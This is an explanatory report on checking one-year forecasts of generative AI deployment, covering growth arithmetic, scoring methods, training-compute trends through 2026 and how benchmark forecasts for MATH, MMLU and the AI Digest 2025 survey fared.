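# Forecasting the pace of generative AI deployment one year ahead

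## What a one-year forecast of AI deployment predicts and how it is checked

Generative AI produces text, code, images, audio or video in response to instructions. It reached a wide public in November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT. Since then developers have trained larger models every year, and software companies have built them into search engines, office programs and programming tools. Many groups, including research institutes, forecasting websites, investment banks and the AI companies themselves, publish forecasts of where the technology and its use will stand in twelve months. These forecasts attract less attention than predictions of when machines will match human intelligence, but they have the advantage that anyone can compare them with the outcome a year later.

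Checking a one-year forecast of AI deployment takes some care because "deployment" covers several quantities that change at different speeds. Whether the forecast was good also depends partly on what it is compared with.

### Size, capability, integration and exposure

Developers train a model by having computers adjust billions of its internal numbers until it reproduces the patterns in a very large body of examples. Researchers usually measure a model's size by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Some developers publish this figure. For other models, researchers estimate it from the number of chips and the length of the training run, when they can find out both.

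Capability is what a model can do. Researchers measure it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to compare models. A newer measure is the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long a human expert would take.

Integration concerns products that use AI models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model from the system that a developer builds around it. GPT-5 is a model, whereas ChatGPT is a system that joins several models to a chat window, web access and links to other applications. Integration has no natural unit, so forecasters can measure it by the number of products on sale, the number of companies that use them, or the share of a job that workers hand over to them.

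Exposure is the number of people the products reach. Companies report weekly or monthly users, while survey organizations ask people whether they have used AI at all. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the adoption of generative AI at nearly 53% of the population within three years, and adoption by organizations at 88%. The figure for organizations can be higher because an organization can count as an adopter when one department uses AI, even if most of its staff have never used it.

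Spending and revenue are related to all four. Spending on data centers pays for future compute, and revenue depends on the number of customers and what they will pay.

Compute is an imperfect proxy for the other quantities, although it is the one most often used. More compute generally makes a better model, but OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than the earlier GPT-4.5, as Bengio and colleagues note, and GPT-5 still beat it on a range of benchmarks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organization RAND, makes the general point that the level of an input does not determine the resulting capability. It is also hard to work out from public records how compute relates to capability. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) assembled a sample of 62 models and found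 both a compute estimate and a 50% time horizon for only seven. The missing data differed by type of model. Of the 27 closed models, which their developers do not offer for download, 19 had no compute estimate, and none of the 35 downloadable models had a time horizon from METR, the organization that publishes the measure.

Bengio and colleagues describe an evaluation gap between capability and integration, in which systems often do well under test conditions but worse in ordinary work. In one study they cite, an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself) wrote code that worked, but people had to do significant work on its documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it. The delay between a capability and its wide use also varies enormously, so a forecaster can be right about next year's benchmark scores and badly wrong about the number of users.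 Sarma and colleagues note that productivity gains from electricity in American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted it, whereas ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. These figures are not quite comparable, since one concerns productivity and the other use, which is itself a reason to keep the two quantities separate.

### Growth arithmetic

Most of these quantities grow by multiplication, and forecasters describe the growth in three ways. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users one January and 40 million the next. Its yearly multiple is 4, and its doubling time is six months because the number of users doubled twice in the year. It grew by about 0.6 orders of magnitude, the base-10 logarithm of 4, where one order of magnitude is a factor of ten.

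If d is the doubling time in months and g the yearly multiple, then

g = 2^(12/d) and d = 12 / log₂(g).

A doubling time of eight months, for example, gives 2^1.5, or about 2.8 times a year.

| Yearly multiple | Doubling time (months) | Orders of magnitude per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 20.5 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 12 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 7.6 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 5.2 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 1.00 |

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, publishes a page of statistics called *Trends in AI* that can be used to check the formula. The page gives the growth of training compute in three equivalent forms: 5 times a year, a doubling every 5.2 months, and 0.7 orders of magnitude a year.

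Small differences in doubling time soon produce large differences in outcome. A forecaster who assumes a doubling time of seven months expects a quantity to grow by a factor of 3.3 in a year. If it actually doubles every five months, it grows by a factor of 5.3 and ends the year at 1.6 times the forecast. After two years, it is 2.6 times the forecast. The measurement date also matters. A quantity on course to quadruple by the end of December has only doubled by the end of June, and at the start of December it is about 3.6 times its January level.

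Some measures grow by adding a roughly constant amount each year. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale, has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason through intermediate steps before they answer. Such measures have no fixed doubling time, so a forecaster should extend them by adding points.

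### Five kinds of forecast

A trend forecast extends the recent growth rate into the future. If a quantity tripled last year, the forecast is that it will triple again. This method has the advantage of using observed data, but, as Sarma and colleagues point out, it assumes the trend will continue, so it cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau.

Other forecasts combine the judgment of many people. The organizer ranks the answers and takes the middle one, the median, which a few extreme answers barely change. If five people predict 120, 200, 250, 300 and 5,000, the median is 250 and the mean is 1,174. AI Futures Project's survey *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, for example, asked for year-end benchmark scores and revenues, among other things. Some organizers recruit superforecasters, people who were unusually accurate in earlier tournaments. Sarma and colleagues find that crowd forecasts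 have a strong record on precise, short-term questions but are much less certain guides to events decades away. A question about a published number one year ahead is both precise and short-term.

A statement of intention comes from someone who can influence the outcome, such as a company that announces a data center or a firm that tells a survey it plans to adopt AI. Such people know things that outsiders don't, but they may have reasons to exaggerate, and their plans can be delayed. Sarma and colleagues treat the capital spending of the large technology companies as an implicit forecast backed by money, but they are wary of it. The firms that spend the most often make the boldest claims, so their spending doesn't independently confirm those claims. A firm may also spend because it fears a rival will get ahead.

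A scenario is a story with dated events. The events depend on one another, and the writers may present the story as one of several plausible courses, so grading it as a flat prediction is a little unfair. A grader can still check each event separately or calculate a pace multiplier, which is the actual speed of events divided by their speed in the scenario. If events that take twelve months in the scenario actually took twenty-four, the multiplier is 0.5.

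The last kind is a yes-or-no prediction about whether a specific event will happen by a deadline. The forecaster can give a probability or simply say yes or no, and this choice determines how the prediction can be scored.

### Scores and baselines

The simplest score for a forecast of a quantity is the error factor, which is the outcome divided by the forecast. If the forecast was 30 million users and the outcome was 40 million, the error factor is 1.33. A ratio is better than a difference because a miss of 10 million is small for a product with a billion users and large for one with 20 million. Error factors of 2 and 0.5 are misses of the same size in opposite directions.

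Judging a forecaster's skill requires a simple baseline, such as no change or a repeat of last year's growth rate, because an error factor close to 1 may only mean that the question was easy. Suppose a quantity stands at 100, the forecast is 110 and the outcome is 130. The error factor is 1.18, but the forecaster predicted only a third of the growth, and a forecast of no change would have scored 1.3. Or suppose the quantity tripled last year, from 33 to 100, and then rises to 400. A forecast of 250 has an error factor of 1.6, which is worse than the 1.33 from assuming that the quantity would triple again. Weather forecasters have long tested their forecasts against the rule that tomorrow will be like today.

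The Brier score is the standard measure for predictions stated as probabilities. It is the average, over all questions, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives three events probabilities of 80%, 60% and 10%, and only the first happens, the squared errors are 0.04, 0.36 and 0.01, and the Brier score is about 0.14. Someone who answered 50% every time would score 0.25. Because the errors are squared, forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. A forecaster who believes an event has an 80% chance can expect a score of 0.16 by saying 80% and 0.20 by saying 100%.

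These scores also need to be compared with a suitable baseline. If one in ten events of a certain kind happens, a person who answers 10% every time will score 0.09 without knowing anything about the particular cases, so a score of 0.14 on those events is poor.

Many published predictions carry no probability, so one can only count how many came true. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the coming year, and the next edition grades them. A prediction is graded "partial" if it had the direction right but failed a specific condition, for instance if the predicted event happened but at a different size. Of 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, 33 were hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. The hit rate is 48% if only full hits count and 57% if partials earn half credit. For the ten predictions made in 2025, which had two hits and five partials, giving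 partials half credit raises the rate from 20% to 45%.

The report rightly rejects comparing its 48% hit rate to a coin toss. Most of its predictions are that some unusual event will happen, such as a particular takeover falling through, and such events happen much less than half the time. Someone who picked them at random would score well below 50%. A forecaster could also get an excellent hit rate by predicting every year that nothing unusual will happen. A hit rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how likely the events were to begin with, which a prediction without a probability leaves out.

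### How a check goes wrong

Sometimes a forecast is wrong because its starting figure was wrong. For example, a forecaster might read that a product has 100 million users and correctly predict that the number will triple. If the published figure was old and the product already had 150 million users, the forecast is 300 million but the outcome is 450 million. The entire error, a factor of 1.5, comes from the starting figure. If the number of users doubles every six months, a figure only three months old is already too low by a factor of about 1.4.

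Definitions also change. A company may switch from reporting weekly users to monthly users, which makes its audience look larger. Benchmarks change too, in subtler ways. Costa compared seven models that METR had measured on both the old and the new version of its time-horizon test, and found that the new version stretched the scale. A model with twice another's horizon on the old version had about 2.3 times the other's horizon on the new one. With only seven models the estimate is rough (anything from 2.0 to 2.6 is compatible with the data), but anyone who joins the two series into one curve will mistake some of the stretching for progress. A score also depends on the model's instructions, how much computing it may use per answer, and who or what judges the result.

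Tests can also reach their ceiling, and leading benchmarks often do so within two years of release, according to Sarma and colleagues. Forecasts near the ceiling can look accurate even when they misjudge the model's error rate. If the forecast is 95% and the outcome is 99%, the error factor is only 1.04, but the model makes one mistake per hundred questions instead of the expected five.

Deciding the true answer to a forecast question, which forecasters call resolution, often takes judgment. The State of AI Report grades its own predictions and tells readers to treat those it marks partly correct "with appropriate suspicion", but it publishes a reason for every verdict, so others can object. AI Futures Project registered its forecasts for 2025 in advance, which guards against quiet revision but not against lenient grading afterwards. An outside source for the resolution is better, but forecasters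 may all rely on the same one. In Costa's audit, METR supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results, so any bias in its methods would affect most of them.

### Why twelve months

Companies and governments mostly set their budgets once a year, and the newer AI rules follow a similar cycle. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires large developers to review their plans for managing catastrophic risks at least once a year. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code through which developers can comply with the EU's AI Act, has a similar twelve-month limit and also, in effect, requires signatories to forecast. They must consider how they expect their models to be developed and used over the next twelve months, estimate when they will have a model that passes the next tier of risk, and describe the protections it would then need.

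The rules themselves depend on forecasts. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The experts who led the drafting of the code wrote it for 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models may pass the threshold within a few years. California set its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. At fivefold growth a year, the compute used in the largest training runs increases tenfold in about 17 months. The California law therefore requires a state department to recommend, by January 2027 and every year after that, whether to change the definition of a frontier model (one of the most capable in existence).

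Epoch AI estimates that a data center drawing a gigawatt of power takes about two years to build, so next year's largest sites are already under construction and forecasters can count them. A year may still be too long for safety preparations. Sarma and colleagues argue that annual assessments will come too late if AI develops as fast as some forecasters expect. They point to the International AI Safety Report, whose first edition appeared in January 2025 and whose writers had to issue two updates before the end of the year.

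## Computing power and model size: extrapolating a fivefold yearly rise

Training compute has one of the longest records of any quantity that forecasters extrapolate a year ahead. Epoch AI found in 2024 that the compute used to train notable models had grown about fourfold a year since 2010. It recommended four to five times a year as the baseline for future growth, before accounting for bottlenecks or speed-ups. Enough time has passed to test that baseline over single years.

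### From parameters to operations

Researchers once described a model's size mainly by its number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. That number doesn't reflect how much text the model learned from. If two models have the same number of parameters and one trains on ten times as much text, it takes ten times as much computation and will usually be better. Training compute reflects both the number of parameters and the amount of text. Parameter counts also became harder to interpret when developers adopted "mixture of experts" designs, which use only some of the parameters for each piece of text, so a very large model can take fairly little computation to train.

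When a developer publishes the parameter count and the amount of data, outsiders can calculate the compute:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

According to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working backward through the model to correct the parameters takes about four more. At that rate, training Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens of text took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

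Without those figures, outsiders estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the length of the run and the utilization, which is the share of top speed that the chips achieve in practice. For example, Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chip, which can perform about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second. At full speed, that would be 246 million × 3,600 × 9.9 × 10^14, or 8.8 × 10^26 FLOP. Large training runs usually achieve 30% to 50% of top speed because chips sit idle while data arrives from memory or other chips, which gives a total of 2.6 to 4.4 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's own estimate is about 5 × 10^26, which would need a utilization of 57%. The difference is unsurprising because the estimate of chip-hours itself relies on vague public statements by xAI.

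If even the chips are unknown, Epoch AI estimates a model's compute by comparing its benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* lists wide margins of error for the Epoch AI data it republishes: a factor of 3 either way for estimates marked "confident", 10 for "likely" and 31 for "speculative". At fivefold yearly growth, even a factor of 3 equals eight months of progress, so a one-year forecast could be wrong by that much without anyone being able to prove it.

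### What the growth consists of

According to Epoch AI's figures of November 2026, training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while training cost has grown 3.5-fold a year. These rates imply that a dollar buys about 1.43 times as much compute each year as it did the year before. This fits Epoch AI's direct measurements of chip performance per dollar, which grew 1.35-fold a year in one analysis and 1.49-fold a year since 2023 in another.

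Developers have raised training compute by using more chips at once, running them for longer and buying better ones. Epoch AI finds that the length of frontier training runs has grown 1.4 times a year since 2020. If cost is roughly the value of the chips in use multiplied by the length of the run, the value of the chips must have grown by 3.5 / 1.4, or 2.5 times a year. The fivefold rise then splits up as

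5 ≈ 2.5 (more chips) × 1.4 (longer runs) × 1.43 (better chips).

On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for a little over half of the growth and the other two factors for about a fifth each. This split is approximate because the rates come from different samples of models. Epoch AI attributes a larger share, about a third, to longer runs, but its estimate covers a period that starts in 2018.

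The supply of chips has grown more slowly than the largest runs. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 led a surge in capacity, and has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. The total stock has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. A stock cannot keep growing faster than the additions to it, so its growth should fall toward 2.5 times a year unless sales growth speeds up again.

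### The trend as a one-year forecast

Epoch AI tested the trend over a longer span in its 2024 analysis. It started from GPT-3, which OpenAI trained with 3 × 10^23 FLOP and released in May 2020, and applied growth of four to five times a year. This gave between 4 and 8 × 10^25 FLOP for December 2023, when Google announced Gemini Ultra. Epoch AI's estimate for Gemini Ultra, 5 × 10^25 FLOP, is within that range, but the growth rate came from data that included Gemini Ultra. A forecaster in 2020 would have found growth rates between three and seven times a year, depending on the choice of models, and would have predicted anywhere from about 2 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

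Single years are a harder test. Each forecast in the table takes the largest known run at the end of a year and multiplies it by the yearly growth rate that Epoch AI had published by then, which was 4 in 2023, 4 to 5 in 2024 and 5 in 2025. The last column shows the error factor for a forecast of no change.

| Largest known run at the start (FLOP) | Trend forecast one year later | Largest known run one year later | Error factor, trend | Error factor, no change |
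|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023: Gemini Ultra, 5 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^26 | Still Gemini Ultra, 5 × 10^25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| End of 2024: Gemini Ultra, 5 × 10^25 | 2 to 2.5 × 10^26 | Grok 4, 5 × 10^26 | 2 to 2.5 | 10 |
| End of 2025: Grok 4, 5 × 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^27 | GPT-6 Astra, 9.4 × 10^26 (early December 2026) | 0.38 | 1.9 |

The trend was four times too high for 2024 and at least two times too low for 2025. It looks well over two times too high for 2026, although the year has a few weeks left. The trend line had reached only about 2.2 × 10^27 by early December, so the current error factor is 0.43.

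On average, the trend forecast did no better than assuming no change. Its typical miss (the geometric mean of the three) was a factor of about 2.9, against 2.7 for the no-change forecast. But its worst miss was a factor of 4, against 10 for the no-change forecast. Three cases are too few to rank the methods, especially when the outcomes are estimates.

Much of the error comes from timing. The record doesn't rise smoothly, because only a few companies can set it and each does so rarely. None of the 2024 models that Epoch AI has estimates for used more than 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. In February 2025, xAI released Grok 3, which used an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. If the first forecast had run for fourteen months instead of twelve, it would have been too low by a factor of 1.8 instead of too high by a factor of 4.

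Even so, growth in the known record has slowed, from about 4.3 times a year between GPT-3 and Gemini Ultra to about 2.7 times a year between the end of 2023 and December 2026. Some of the slowdown may not be real, since developers now disclose less about their largest models.

### The largest runs of 2025 and 2026

Forecasters still disagree about what happened in 2025. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), a self-assessment of the AI 2027 scenario, estimates that no leading company carried out a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. It describes the uncertainty about the largest run as extremely wide. It judges most of the scenario's other compute predictions to be on pace.

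Epoch AI's figures give mixed support to the AI Futures Project's judgment. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which would make Grok 4 nearly eight times larger and contradict that judgment. But the GPT-4.5 figure is one of the list's low-precision estimates, and Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) implies a much larger run. Epoch AI expects GPT-4.5 to have cost only slightly less to train than Grok 4, which it puts at around $500 million. If the cost comparison is right, the two runs were of similar size and the AI Futures Project's judgment holds. The disagreement is mostly about the size of GPT-4.5's training run, which only OpenAI could confirm.

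In the same article, Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 had used less. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and Our World in Data reports that its estimated training compute, about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, is the highest in Epoch AI's database. The prediction was therefore correct, but the estimate is only about twice Grok 4's, far less than a fivefold increase.

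In September 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked forecasters whether anyone would complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP, the next round number, before June 2027 (*Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model*, 2025). If training compute had grown fivefold a year from Grok 4's release, it would have passed that level around the end of 2025. GPT-6 Astra falls just short of it, by much less than the margin of error.

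At least one leading developer has mostly used much smaller runs. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic stated in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year had used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including the later stages of training. Vladimir Nesov, who writes there about training compute, replied that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more, since the statement covered only "most" of the models.

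### How compute and capability came apart

A forecaster who predicted compute correctly could still have misjudged the models. Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Until 2024, pretraining typically used about a hundred times as much compute as all later training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to make reinforcement learning work well at a much larger scale. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let developers cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold for the same performance. OpenAI applied them to a smaller model to make GPT-5.

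The best evidence for this effect comes from comparing models that predict text about equally well. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, sets out the limits of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after pretraining. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the article, OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 have the same loss of about 0.904 but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capability. GPT-4.5 has a clearly better loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but a lower score (137 against 149), so a forecast based on pretraining loss alone would have ranked the two in the wrong order.

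Counting operations also understates reinforcement learning's share of chip time and money if chips achieve much lower utilization during this stage than during pretraining, as Denain and Wu (2026) assume in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*.

Reasoning models also use more computation when answering. A developer can raise a model's scores without more training by letting it take more intermediate steps. Epoch AI therefore does not infer training compute from the scores of models such as o1 and o3.

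Training compute also excludes the experiments that come before the final run. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took about 10% of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. The shares at two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, were about 12% and 23%. Total research compute can therefore grow in a year when the largest run doesn't. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, says a company would choose this to be sure it has the right algorithm before it pays for a large run.

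By late 2026 the model with the largest known training run no longer had the highest score. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, two points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. In November Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Public records don't show whether Fable 5.2 took more compute than GPT-6 Astra. About half of the notable models in Epoch AI's database have no compute figure, and many of these are the newest leading models. The missing figures are also a serious problem for the one-year test, because a single undisclosed run of 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP would make the 2026 forecast exactly right instead of clearly wrong.

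### How long the growth can last

One reason to expect slower growth is that training runs can't usefully get much longer. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date. A run that lasts L years has to start L years earlier, with the chips and methods of that time. If chips and methods together improve by a factor of g each year, the value of the run is proportional to

L × g^(−L),

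which is greatest when L = 1 / ln g. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve about 3 times a year and chip performance per dollar about 1.35 times, so g is about 4.05 and the best length is 8.6 months. Anyone who trains for longer would have done better to wait and start with improved tools. Epoch AI expects frontier runs to reach this limit around May 2027, though its range extends from August 2025 to September 2029. Without longer runs, fivefold growth would fall to about 3.6 times a year, other things being equal.

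The supply of chips is a tighter constraint in the long run. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's computing power had been growing about fourfold a year while the world's total tripled. If the two companies start with 20% and both rates continue, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, they can grow only as fast as the total. Fourfold growth would then require the world to more than double its spending on AI chips and data centers every year, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI considers that feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

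Together, the two limits imply much slower growth than today's. If training runs stop getting longer and use a constant share of the world's chips, the computing power used per run grows only as fast as the total stock, whose growth rate is heading toward 2.5 times a year.

None of this has to happen within the next year or two, and Epoch AI still writes that the trends appear set to continue through 2030. Developers can enlarge their final runs by moving compute from experiments. Epoch AI also argued in 2025 that the gains reinforcement learning offered for little compute would run out. By one estimate, the compute used for it was growing tenfold every four months, which would soon make it a large part of the total. Further gains would then need larger runs overall.

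The data centers also exist already or, since they take about two years to build, are well under way. The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of about 1.5 million H100 chips, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest site of December 2025 could repeat GPT-4's training more than 20 times a month, and expected Colossus 2 to more than double that by the end of 2026. At that capacity, a training run of 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, the size the trend predicted for 2026, would take less than three months. If the 2026 shortfall is real, it therefore reflects how developers chose to use their chips more than how many they had.

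Fivefold growth from GPT-6 Astra would give a training run of 4.7 × 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2027. Lee expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to be able to complete more than 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by then, which is enough computing power to finish the larger run in about four weeks.

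## Benchmark scores: year-ahead forecasts from 2021 to 2026

Developers often keep training compute secret but advertise benchmark scores, so anyone can check a forecast of those scores. Scores are harder to extrapolate than compute, though, because a percentage can't exceed 100 and a single new model can raise a record by more than 40 points in a day.

### MATH and MMLU, 2021 to 2023

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025. MATH, which his research group had built, consists of math contest problems. MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to postgraduate level. The other two test whether models can recognize actions in video (Something Something v2) and classify pictures altered to fool them (adversarial CIFAR-10).

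Between 60 and 70 people took part through Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. They gave probability distributions, so Steinhardt could check the width of their ranges as well as their central estimates.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 30, 2022 | Outcome | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | 4.0 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | 1.18 |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | 1.03 |
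| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | 0.95 |

The outcomes for MATH and MMLU both fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. The best MATH score in August 2021 was 6.9%, and the forecasters didn't expect it to pass 50% until 2025, which Steinhardt had still found surprisingly fast.

The MATH forecast missed by so much largely because of timing. Google published Minerva, the model that scored 50.3%, on the day the forecasts came due. Until then the record was about 7%, according to Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). If the deadline had been one day earlier, the forecast would have been almost twice the outcome, and a forecast of no change would have been nearly perfect. The same forecasters would still have been much too low the following year, since they expected only 21% for June 2023.

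Poor incentives don't explain much of the error, although the prize money came to only about $20 per person for each yearly question and Hypermind's software limited how wide a range people could enter. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, around $2,500 to forecast the MATH score for 2026, with no such limit. The score reached in June 2022 was already near the 75th percentile of their 2026 forecast.

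Forecasters did better the following year. In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023. MATH reached 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the MMLU outcome fell at the 66th. Forecasters on the public website Metaculus did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters had a month longer than either. Their range for MATH contained the outcome, but the MMLU outcome again fell far outside their range. In July their median for MMLU was 72.5%, although Steinhardt calculated that combining two models already published would give 74.2%.

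Steinhardt had also published his reasoning, so he could check whether he was right for the right reasons. He had listed several possible sources of improvement on MATH and expected only some to work out, but most did. He had also forgotten that larger models usually train on more data.

Outsiders forecasting MMLU scores were partly predicting when OpenAI would publish a result it already had. GPT-4 set the 2023 MMLU record, and one Hypermind participant commented on Steinhardt's article that they had skipped the MMLU question because they knew GPT-4's score many months before the public did.

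Forecast accuracy also depended on the questions' rules. Steinhardt's questions excluded calculators, because many contest problems become easy for a program that can try a thousand possibilities. Soon after the 2023 deadline, GPT-4 scored 84.3% on MATH with a tool for running code. A forecaster who predicted 84% but assumed tools would count would have missed by 14 points despite understanding the technology well.

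MATH and MMLU have long been too easy to separate the leading models. They are now useful only as a record of how forecasters reacted to a sudden acceleration. Forecasters missed it badly, then mostly caught up within a year.

### A longer horizon

In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose organizers asked them to forecast AI benchmark scores for 2024, more than two years ahead. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the experts assigned probabilities of 21% on MATH, 25% on MMLU and 44% on QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension on long texts, to the scores that models eventually reached. The superforecasters assigned 9%, 7% and 20%. The experts gave an 8.6% chance, and the superforecasters 2.3%, that an AI system would perform at gold-medal level in the International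 Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when one did.

No single one of these results proves that the experts were wrong, because an event with a 25% probability should happen a quarter of the time. Four surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence of error, but weaker than four independent misses would be, because all four depended on the same advances in language models. In the same tournament, the forecasters expected green hydrogen to become much cheaper than it did, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology.

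The superforecasters did poorly partly because they missed recent news. In the tournament's first stage, their 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, only five points above the score Minerva had just achieved. Steinhardt suggests that the AI experts did better partly because they had heard of Minerva in time. The experts' final median for 2024 was 80%, almost the same as his own 80.7%, but their 95th percentile was 95% and his was 97.5%. His forecast therefore gave more probability to a near-perfect score, which Metaculus forecasters a year later considered quite possible.

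The Forecasting Research Institute had resolved 38 questions by 2025, most of them not about AI benchmarks. Across all 38, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules: assuming no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy considerably, but there is no sign that even the median beat the trend rule.

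### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) describes a larger test of one-year forecasts. Between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025, 421 people forecast where AI would stand on December 31, 2025.

AI Digest, a website that follows AI trends, recruited most of the respondents through its newsletter and social media, so they were far from a random sample. Epoch AI analyzed their answers. 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 90% expected this by 2040. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. A few had serious forecasting credentials, including Ajeya Cotra, an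 AI forecasting researcher who came third.

Five questions asked for the best score on a benchmark related to AI research:

- RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning problems, on which 0 is the performance of the starting code and 1 is a baseline set by human experts.
- SWE-bench Verified has 500 real software problems from the code-sharing site GitHub.
- Cybench has 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions.
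- OSWorld tests simple computer use, such as adding page numbers to a document.
- FrontierMath has several hundred extremely hard mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Outcome | Error factor, forecast | Error factor, no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 (0.61 after o3) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.03 | 1.85 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% | 0.92 | 1.13 |
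| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.32 | 2.34 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.21 | 2.96 |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% | 1.02 | 1.70 |

OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 while the survey was open, so three benchmarks have two starting scores. The last column uses the later score, which is the harder baseline to beat.

The median forecast was more accurate than a forecast of no change on all five. It was typically off by a factor of 1.13, compared with 1.9 for no change and about 2.9 for the yearly trend forecasts of training compute. The maximum score of 100% makes the benchmark forecasters look somewhat better, since a forecast of 88% can be too low by a factor of at most 1.14.

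The respondents also judged their own uncertainty well. Between 127 and 149 of them gave a valid 80% range for each benchmark, and the share of these ranges that contained the outcome varied from 70% on Cybench to 87% on SWE-bench Verified.

Some of the outcomes are less reliable than their decimal places suggest. The RE-Bench result comes from testing Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems, and Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if tested. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, and about a tenth of the tasks rely on live web pages, so the test at the end of the year differed from the one for which respondents had forecast scores.

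### Wrong starting points and a well-timed surprise

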